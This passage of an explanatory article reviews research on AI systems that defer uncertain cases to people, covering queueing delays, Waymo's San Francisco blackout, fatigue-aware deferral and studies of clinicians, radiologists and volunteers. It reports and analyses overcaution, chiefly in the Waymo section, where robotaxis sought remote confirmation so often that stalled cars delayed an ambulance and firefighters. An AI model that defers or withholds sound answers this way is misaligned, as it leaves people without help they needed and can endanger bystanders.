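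Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by adding simulated experts who each knew a different group of dog breeds. The classifier and the whole system both got worse, even though the added expertise should have helped. On each training case, their remedy rewards only the expert the model currently ranks highest among those who were right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring answers separately from experts.

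Buyers can check a deferring system by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on the same data. If the ordinary model is clearly more accurate on the same cases, some of the deferrals result from poor training.

### Waiting time and the cost of one more case

A fixed charge has a further weakness, which no training method can repair: the cost of a deferral depends on how many other cases are waiting. Consider a single reviewer who can handle 10 cases an hour. Cases arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Review times vary randomly around an average of 6 minutes (in technical terms, they follow an exponential distribution). The reviewer takes cases in order and never stops, no case leaves the queue, and the process has run long enough to settle. With a arrivals an hour, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

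T = 1 / (10 − a)

The last column of the table shows the total time, in hours, that one more case adds, counting its own time and the delay it causes to other cases. The formula is 10 / (10 − a)².

| Arrivals per hour | Average time per case | Average number waiting or under review | Total time added by one more case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 minutes | 1.5 | 38 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 | 2.5 hours |
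| 9 | 60 minutes | 9 | 10 hours |
| 9.5 | 120 minutes | 19 | 40 hours |

Going from 9 to 9.5 arrivals an hour doubles the average time. A deferral penalty that correctly reflected the delay at 6 arrivals an hour would be 64 times too low at 9.5. A penalty set for the busy period would be too high when arrivals are slow, and would keep cases from an idle reviewer.

The deferral rule largely determines how many cases reach the reviewer. Suppose a system receives 30 cases an hour and the reviewer can handle an average of 10. If the system defers 20% of cases, the reviewer gets 6 an hour, and each takes an average of 15 minutes, including waiting time. At 32%, the reviewer gets 9.6 an hour, and the average rises to two and a half hours. At 34%, cases arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, and the backlog grows as long as that continues. Slightly excessive caution may therefore add little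 delay on a quiet day but bring the whole process to a halt on a busy one.

These times depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the average time at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be 63 minutes instead of 120. If two reviewers shared one queue of 19 arrivals an hour, the average would be about 62 minutes. In both cases, delay still climbs steeply near full capacity. Real reviewers might also hurry when the queue is long, which would shorten delays but cause more errors.

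The least realistic assumption is that cases arrive independently. A new scanner, an unfamiliar disease or a change in how a hospital writes its notes can make a system unsure about many cases at once. The system then sends a surge of cases to a team staffed only for an average day.

### The San Francisco blackout

A surge of this kind stranded Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city and traffic lights went dark. The taxis drive themselves rather than advise a driver, but like decision-support tools that defer, they send uncertain cases to a person and wait for a response.

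Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers do, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests. These backed up, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

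City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, more than 1,500 of the cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. At least 63 needed someone to retrieve them in person. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The backlog also delayed calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which was an emergency channel for clearing it. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

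KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one operator for every 43 cars, and fewer were available per car if they did not all work at once. The Voice of San Francisco also gives the number of operators as 70, although SFCTA reports that the company declined to state the ratio of operators to cars. One operator for every 43 cars can be enough when cars rarely need help and need it at unrelated times, but it gives little protection when hundreds of cars meet the same problem within minutes.

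Nobody outside Waymo can say how many of the requests were unnecessary. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative cited trade secrets when state regulators asked for the number of stalled cars and the order of events. The best evidence of excess caution is Waymo's own fix, which gave the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This suggests the company had concluded that the cars asked too often, but it doesn't establish that every car could safely have proceeded without asking.

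The repair also suits the problem because the cars all needed help with variations of one question, whether to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Information about the outage could therefore replace many separate confirmations. Similarly, if a hospital's software handles images from a new scanner poorly, recalibrating the software for that scanner would do more good than reviewing the scans one at a time.

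Outside critics put more of the blame on how Waymo managed the fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor sorting of requests might have caused longer delays than the shortage of operators alone. Some stalled cars were blocking others, so the order in which operators freed them mattered.

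Smith also draws attention to what a car does while it waits. In the simple queue above, a waiting case delays the cases behind it but creates no new ones. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause problems for other cars, including other Waymos, so a backlog can create new cases. A scan waiting to be read is less disruptive, but designers still need to decide what happens to the patient in the meantime.

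Waymo has since told the city that it improved its staffing for major incidents and its handling of dark signals, but it did not say how many people it had added. In November 2026, it paused service in San Francisco after flooding left several cars stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused service before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*), which is close to what Koopman recommended. Pausing early means abstaining on every trip, but it keeps the streets clear and gives passengers time to make other plans.

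### Deferral rules that take account of workload

Several methods published in 2026 build the reviewer's limits into the deferral rule. The simplest limit is a fixed share of cases, such as 10%. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best cases to send people under this limit are those where their accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. If the model has a 55% chance of being right on one case and the person 60%, review gains 5 percentage points. If the chances on another are 75% and 95%, it gains 20. A confidence threshold would send the first case, although review gains more on the second.

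Their system does this by subtracting a "shadow price" from each reviewer's expected accuracy. The price rises when a reviewer has received more than their planned share of cases and falls when they have received less. In tests on tables, images and text, with both people and language models as reviewers, the method did better than assigning cases at random in the same proportions. However, random assignment is a weak baseline, and the result does not show how much the method gains over a well-chosen threshold.

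A planned share also ignores the actual queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the threshold move with it. Their rule has the same form as Chow's and defers a language model's answer when its probability of being correct is below

1 − M / E

where E is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the cost of the deferral, including the waiting it causes now and later.

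Suppose a session has one question left. The penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 5 for a review, and 1 per round for each waiting case. In each round, the reviewers have an even chance of finishing one case. Their formulas then give a threshold for answering without review of 94% when the queue is empty, 74% when 10 cases are waiting, and 34% when 30 are waiting. An answer with an 80% chance of being right should therefore go to a reviewer when the queue is empty and straight to the user when 10 cases are waiting.

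Saketos and colleagues tested the method on medical entrance exam questions answered by the small model Qwen3-4B. They measured how much more loss it incurred over 50,000 rounds than an ideal policy that knew the model's accuracy from the start. When reviewers finished each case before the next arrived, tracking the queue made no difference. When reviewers were slower, deferred cases accumulated, and the method had to track the queue to keep the extra loss low. The test assumed that reviewers are always right, which is optimistic.

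The method also has to learn how reliable the model is from only the cases it defers, because nobody checks the others. It therefore starts with a low estimate and defers more at first. This suggests that excessive caution is easier to correct than overconfidence, provided that someone compares the reviewers' decisions with the model's answers. That comparison can show that an overcautious system withheld correct answers, but it misses the errors that an overconfident system didn't defer.

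Reviewers also become less accurate as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, 1,000 healthy cases would produce about 173 false alarms in the early morning and 283 in the late morning. A deferral rule that relies on a reviewer's average accuracy would send them too few cases at the start and too many at the end.

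*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy over a session as a curve that rises briefly as they warm up and then falls. With one of the paper's sample settings and a session of 100 cases, the person is right 91% of the time after 25 reviews, 73% after 50 and 54% after 75. A model that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than the person after about 36 reviews. From then on, deferring an average case to the person would make the decision slower and less accurate.

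Zhang and colleagues train the deferral rule to account for this decline in advance, so that the person spends their best hours on the cases that need them. Their method was more accurate than earlier ones at the same coverage on four image collections, even with simulated people whose fatigue patterns were not in the training data. But the simulated people tired on a fixed schedule, never recovered during a session and were equally accurate on easy and hard cases. The training also sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. To reach 40% coverage, for example, the system must send the person at least 55% of cases, whether or not that many need review.

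Mou and colleagues' system defers less to a person when the accuracy of their recent decisions drops, without assuming any particular curve. It beat standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were again simulated, although for the photographs the researchers copied the changes in accuracy from real annotators. The method requires prompt feedback on whether each decision was right. That is feasible for labelling photographs, but a radiologist may wait months or years to learn that a scan was misread.

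### Selective referral in medicine

Evidence from real clinical decisions is stronger for simpler systems. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, which adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic model. CoDoC uses the model's confidence scores and clinicians' past decisions on the same cases to learn which scores should send a case to a clinician. It doesn't need the images, and the model doesn't have to be retrained.

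On archived UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. Because these results come from decisions clinicians had already made, they cannot show how clinicians would judge cases they knew the software had declined.

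Breast-screening programmes have since tested related systems on current patients. In the German PRAIM study (2025), the software marked scans that it rated normal with high confidence, warned radiologists if they cleared a scan that it rated highly suspicious, and left the rest unmarked. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and using it did not lead them to call back more women for further tests. The study covered more than 460,000 women, but the radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences between the two groups of women may explain part of the gain.

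The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those that the software scored as highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 also cover cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which screening may have missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, so the lower workload did not lead to more of these cancers.

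MASAI is the strongest evidence that software can direct scarce human attention without harming patients. Radiologists in the trial also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the results cannot separate the benefit of those marks from the benefit of allocating radiologists by risk. The trial supports dropping the second reading for most women, but it did not test dropping both readings, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

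## How people decide when the system withholds its answer

Researchers usually test a deferral rule on recorded decisions, as they did with CoDoC on archived mammograms. For each case the system would defer, they look up what a person decided without any AI and count that as the outcome. This assumes that people who learn that the AI has declined a case will decide it as they would have without the AI. Any answer threshold calculated from a reviewer's past accuracy depends on the same assumption. Experiments with clinicians and with online volunteers have both found that telling people that the AI abstained changes their decisions, though in different directions.

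### Clinicians and the missing score

Jabbour and colleagues wrote 45 short cases from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses. An AI model trained on X-rays and clinical data gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the condition was probably present.

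The 259 participants, most of them senior hospital physicians, worked through nine cases online, judging how likely each condition was and choosing treatments. The first three cases had no AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see only some. The researchers had picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, of which only about 10% were right. The group of 134 saw a message in place of these scores, telling them that the model deferred to them. They still saw the scores for the remaining predictions, 91% of which were right, including those for the same patient's other conditions.

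The table gives the results for the conditions with unreliable scores.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments, where the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, where the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad scores restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that clinicians lost by seeing them, but they still made a different pattern of errors than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians left 42 of every 100 conditions untreated after an abstention, compared with 31 when they worked alone, a statistically significant increase of 35%. Missed diagnoses rose 18%, from 39 to 46 per 100, which could be chance. Slightly fewer false diagnoses offset this rise, so overall diagnostic accuracy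 hardly changed. A simulation that reused clinicians' unaided decisions for abstained cases would have predicted about a quarter fewer missed treatments than occurred.

Clinicians also missed as many treatments with the scores hidden as with the scores shown. If a patient has a condition, a wrong score is one below 50, which indicates that the condition is probably absent. Clinicians therefore missed about as many treatments after a deferral message as after a wrong "no". Hiding the scores instead helped patients without the condition, who received fewer unneeded treatments.

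The evidence that treatment accuracy fell from 62% to 55% is weaker than the evidence that missed treatments rose. The fall in accuracy was not statistically significant, and error rates of 41% and 42% imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%. All these figures are estimates from statistical models, so they may not agree exactly.

### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians, before they saw any deferrals, to choose the answer that a deferring tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The link between the message and wrong "no" answers suggests that this precaution did not fully work. But if clinicians had taken the message to mean the condition was absent, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without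 AI, and that rate stayed the same.

Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew attention to the conditions they described. A clinician who sees a score of 90 for pneumonia may look less carefully for heart failure.

The abstention may also have made cases seem harder. Average difficulty ratings on a four-step scale were 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every score visible and 1.27 with some hidden. The differences are small, and the researchers did not test them for significance. Difficulty alone would probably increase errors in both directions, so this explanation works only if doubt also makes clinicians reluctant to treat.

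Further experiments could separate these explanations. If visible scores draw attention away from the hidden condition, hiding all three scores for a patient should remove the extra misses. If clinicians take a deferral to mean that the condition is absent, hiding all three scores should produce extra misses for all three conditions. Telling clinicians that a score is missing for a technical reason, such as a file that failed to load, should stop them from making that inference but leave any effect of the other scores. To test the effect of perceived difficulty, researchers could tell clinicians working without AI that their colleagues had found a case hard.

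Experience with decision-support software might help. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used it in their practice, and by 13 points among the 181 who had not. Perhaps people learn what a deferral means. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

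### An online survey with an almost perfect filter

The survey took about 20 minutes and involved no live patients, so clinicians may have been less careful than they would be on a ward. The three unaided cases always came first. Missed treatments rose in the later cases, by 10 points in one group and 11 in the other, and hurrying towards the end could explain part of both increases. Misses did not rise for conditions with accurate scores, which is evidence against that explanation, but those scores were also helping clinicians and could have offset the effect of hurrying.

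A larger limitation is that the researchers chose which scores to hide by checking them against the correct diagnoses. This let them isolate the effect of the message, but no working system has the correct diagnoses in advance. A real system with an unreliable confidence score would also hide many correct predictions that would have helped clinicians.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of when hiding a score improves accuracy. When the scores were right 10% of the time, diagnostic accuracy was 8 points higher with them hidden than with them shown. When they were right 91% of the time, showing them raised accuracy from 80% without AI to 86%. If the effect changes evenly between these two points, showing scores starts to help once they are right about 56% of the time. The two sets of cases differed in other ways, so this figure is only a guide, but it suggests that withholding scores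 that are right 70% of the time would make these clinicians less accurate on average.

### Four captions for the same kind of image

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) varied the message people saw with deferred cases. Their 198 online participants judged whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. After practising with an AI model that sorts such images and defers some to people, each participant judged 80 deferred images, 20 with each of four captions. The researchers chose the images so that the model's own prediction was right for half of them.

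| Caption | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image number only | 58.4% |
| "AI model deferred." | 61.9% |
| "AI model predicts no animal present." | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present." | about 59% |

The captions with a prediction stated whichever answer the model had produced. Their accuracy figures were calculated by subtraction, because the paper reports averages over pairs of captions.

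Telling people only that the system had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think that people inferred the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long anyone looked. Perceived difficulty may therefore have helped in this study and hurt in the clinical one. Both explanations could be right, because a longer look at a photograph can reveal an animal on the horizon, while rereading a short case summary may give a doctor nothing new.

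Showing people the model's prediction did harm overall. Compared with the plain caption, a prediction on its own raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had judged correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model had misjudged. People followed the prediction more when they were unsure, and they tended to struggle with the same images as the model.

Given those two effects, showing a prediction helps on balance only if it is right more than about 63% of the time. The model was right on 58% of all the images it deferred in the researchers' test collection, so hiding its predictions made sense. The break-even point for the clinicians was similar, at roughly 56%. Both tasks involved yes-or-no judgements, where random guessing is right half the time, so in these two studies hiding an answer helped only when the answer was little better than chance. Many answer thresholds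 are set much higher than that.

Differences between the two experiments could explain why the deferral message helped in only one. The volunteers answered a single question about each photograph, so no other prediction competed for their attention. Their comparison was also better controlled, because every participant saw all four captions in a mixed order. But Bondi and colleagues did not report missed animals separately from false sightings, so a shift towards answering "absent", like the clinicians', might be hidden in their averages. They doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

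### What better wording can repair

The best-supported change is to leave out unreliable guesses, since accuracy was about 3 points higher when people saw only "AI model deferred." than when they saw the same statement with a prediction.

Different wording might also stop people from assuming that a condition is absent when the system gives no answer about it. Telling clinicians that the model defers to them makes them responsible for the decision but doesn't remind them what they still have to check. A message such as "Heart failure not assessed: consider it separately" would name the condition they might overlook. This message would need its own trial, because the clinicians in the survey missed more treatments even though they had passed a test on what a deferral means.

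A message could also report how earlier deferred cases turned out, because an abstention can be evidence about the case. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with the rarer class making up 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. If that class was equally rare among the test scans, it made up roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred ones, four to five times its usual share. A radiologist should therefore suspect the rare condition more when such a system defers. Treating the message as neutral would be a mistake, and leaning towards "absent" would be a worse one. Canvas Dx's graded indeterminate results already give clinicians some of this information.

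No message can supply knowledge that the person lacks. On images the model had misjudged, Bondi and colleagues' participants did no better than guessing, with 50.6% accuracy across the three captions other than the bare prediction. A clearer photograph would help more than a clearer caption. In medicine, the equivalent might be another test or a second opinion.

The mix of deferred cases can also affect people's judgement, whatever message they see. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 galaxy images that a system had deferred into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants classified 72% of the smooth images correctly when half the images were smooth, 62% when nine in ten were, and 79% when only one in ten was. People did worse on whichever kind was common, whereas the usual concern in baggage screening is that screeners overlook rare weapons.

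Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In an exploratory analysis of the lopsided sets, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong, which fits this account. Warning reviewers that deferred cases may be mostly of one kind might help, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers also set the proportions themselves, and a real system's deferrals may be less extreme.

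These results suggest that the reviewer's accuracy depends on the deferral rule. A hospital that changes its threshold changes which cases reach the radiologist, which may change how well the radiologist judges them. The accuracy figure used to set the threshold could then be out of date as soon as the new threshold takes effect.

### Effects on later advice

Abstaining on one case can affect how people treat the system's advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. One group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions. The other group received advice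 every time. The researchers chose those two decisions at random, and the advice they withheld would have been sound.

Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, those who had experienced abstentions accepted the advice 53% of the time, versus 38% for those who had always received advice. Among the other 340, acceptance was 68% after abstentions and 73% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response seems to depend on how skilled they believed they were.

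Abstention seems mainly to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the AI advised every time, but went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement, and the self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. However, reported effort accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

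The result supports selective advice, even when the system is silent for no good reason. But the two extra pieces of advice the comparison group received could contradict good choices. On both decisions, the AI recommended one of two equally good options, chosen so that anyone who had already picked the other was told to switch. The researchers found no link between the number of such disagreements and later acceptance, but an adviser that confirmed good choices might have kept the experts' attention without withholding anything.

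## How people respond to stated low confidence

An unsure system can show its answer with a low confidence figure instead of withholding it. The person then decides how much weight to give the answer, and someone who weighed it correctly would on average do no worse for having seen it. In experiments, people follow advice much less often when the stated confidence is low. This protects them from poor advice, but if the system is underconfident, they also disregard answers that would have helped.

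### The cost of understated confidence

Li and colleagues tested how an AI's stated confidence affects people's decisions. They asked 126 online volunteers to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got 65% right, and the AI got 70%. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was equally accurate for three groups of participants, but its average stated confidence differed between them.

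| Average stated confidence | Disuse rate | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 83% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 73% | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 73% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |

The two middle columns are averages per person over 30 test photographs, calculated from the published disuse rates and gains.

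The disuse rate is the share of the AI's correct answers to which a participant did not switch. It includes cases where the participant had already chosen the right city and had no switch to make, which is much of the reason the rate was as high as 73% even for a calibrated AI. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs, so the rise from 73% to 83% means that the average participant corrected 3.5 mistakes instead of 5.7, a drop of almost 40%.

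Underconfidence and overconfidence did about equal harm in this task. People left more of their own mistakes uncorrected with the underconfident AI and gave up more right answers with the overconfident one. The near-equality holds only if every error counts the same. Overconfidence would be worse wherever following bad advice does more damage than ignoring good advice.

Of the 42 people who worked with the underconfident AI, only 12 (29%) recognised it as underconfident. They had little chance to find out, because they practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers and could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses.

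In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants at the start whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and gave them the right answer after each practice photograph. About three-quarters of those with the underconfident AI then described it correctly, but their accuracy rose by only 7.0 points, compared with 12.5 points for people with the calibrated AI. They also trusted its predictions less than the uninformed group had (4.4 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), although the predictions were just as good. People who learned that their AI was overconfident followed less of its bad advice, but also less of its good advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, close to the earlier 7.2.

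The warning described the direction of the error but not its size. To use it, participants would have had to work out that each figure was about 10 points too low, correct it, and compare the result with their own chance of being right. Developers who know the size of the error can correct the figures themselves, and the gap between the groups suggests this would raise accuracy by about 5 points.

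### Confidence expressed in words

AI systems can express doubt in words as well as percentages. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) used words in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* because people disagree about what a figure such as 75% means. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After a first attempt, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, with a note in Italian describing it as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

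The researchers measured how people who started with a wrong answer responded to correct advice from the AI. Their index is above 1 when people reject the advice more often than they accept it. It was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident, 1.44 when it was moderately confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident.

The study's main comparison is harder to apply to underconfidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated". Calibrated meant high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and miscalibrated meant the reverse. The comparison therefore tests whether confidence separates good advice from bad, which is closer to ranking than to calibration. No participant saw an AI that was simply underconfident, which would have expressed only slight confidence in most of its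 answers.

People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. For someone with that success rate, a slightly confident AI's advice is worth taking if it is right half the time, or even 40% of the time. Participants may have considered how sure the AI sounded instead of whether it was more likely to be right than they were.

Participants also rated confident advice as more useful. On a four-point scale, they rated highly confident advice 2.48 on average and slightly confident advice 1.87, but rated calibrated advice only 0.12 points higher than miscalibrated advice. A developer who tuned a system to please its users would therefore gain more by raising its stated confidence than by calibrating it.

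The wording matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Making people more sceptical helps if the hedged answers are often wrong, but if most are right, it can produce the rejections that Fregosi and colleagues measured.

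### Radiologists and uncertain predictions

Professionals might be better than volunteers at using an uncertain prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists, who judged chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each possible finding, or both. The researchers treated the average judgement of five chest specialists as the right answer.

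The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by their likelihood of having a condition. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their average error, the gap between their stated probability and the right answer (1 if the condition was present, 0 if it was absent), did not improve. It was 0.226 with the X-ray alone and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.003 when the AI's predictions were added. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%.

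Although the average effect was flat, the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when the predicted chance of a condition was below 20%, and worse when it was in the middle of the range. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure and hurt those who would have been confident that the condition was absent. Few predictions were above 80%, so the study provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to a confident "yes".

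Unfamiliarity with the tool is probably not the main reason. The radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it inaccurate. The 78% figure is less certain because it depends on whose judgement counts as right. When the standard was instead the average judgement of the other participating radiologists, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. The harm from uncertain predictions persisted under several alternative standards.

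### Why an uncertain prediction can do harm

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people combine two opinions, using the log-odds scale described earlier for Platt scaling:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before seeing it)

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 both to their own view (d) and to the AI's evidence (b), counting only what that evidence adds to their own knowledge. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own view.

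Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because someone who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists also make the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Taken on its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is twice the usual rate. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence, using the estimated weights, moves from 50% to 56%. But the AI's estimate probably reflects the same shadow. If the AI usually gives more than 30% for X-rays that radiologists put at 50%, its 30% is a reason to go below 50%.

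The data fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, whereas an ideal reader would have given lower ones. The researchers estimated that treating the prediction as independent would make a radiologist adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the prediction increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25%, the same mistake would produce an adjustment in the right direction and no larger than it should be, and seeing the prediction reduced the error by 0.095. In the remaining 52%, the adjustment would be in the right direction but might be too large, and the error rose by 0.032.

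The AI's calibration may be part of the problem. In the largest group of radiologists, the AI's average prediction was about 31%, while the specialists found each of the two main conditions in roughly 15% of patients. If that average refers to the same two conditions, the AI overstated the chance of disease. Radiologists who moved towards its mid-range figures would then have made errors even if they weren't confused about independence. Recalibrating the figures before showing them would help to separate the two explanations.

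### Assigning cases to the AI or the radiologist alone

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI's prediction should decide each case. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss costs enough, a radiologist should decide 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The split that minimises errors would also save $4.90 per patient compared with having unaided radiologists read every case.

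Few cases go to a radiologist with the AI's help because either the AI alone or the radiologist alone usually does better. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Seeing the prediction did not save them time. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and they were most accurate when they did not see its prediction.

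This result supports deferring uncertain cases and hiding the prediction, but the experiment did not test real deferral. Radiologists who worked without the AI had no reason to think its prediction for the patient was uncertain. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians knew that the model had deferred, and they missed more treatments. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that sorting cases this way may change how difficult radiologists expect them to be.

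The conclusion also depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined their own judgement with the AI's ideally, they would outperform 86% of unaided radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone, and many more cases would then go to a radiologist with the AI's help. Training might achieve some of that gain. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, radiologists who saw the software's marks found more cancers, so assistance can work with a different tool and task.

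### Showing loan specialists less detail

When a person must decide every case, designers can't divide the work this way, but they can choose how much of the AI's confidence that person sees. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who approved or denied simplified versions of real loan applications. Some worked without the AI, some saw its full score for each application, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

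The specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were the most accurate, by 4 percentage points over those who saw the full score and 6 points over those who worked alone. They were also about 7% faster than those who saw the full score.

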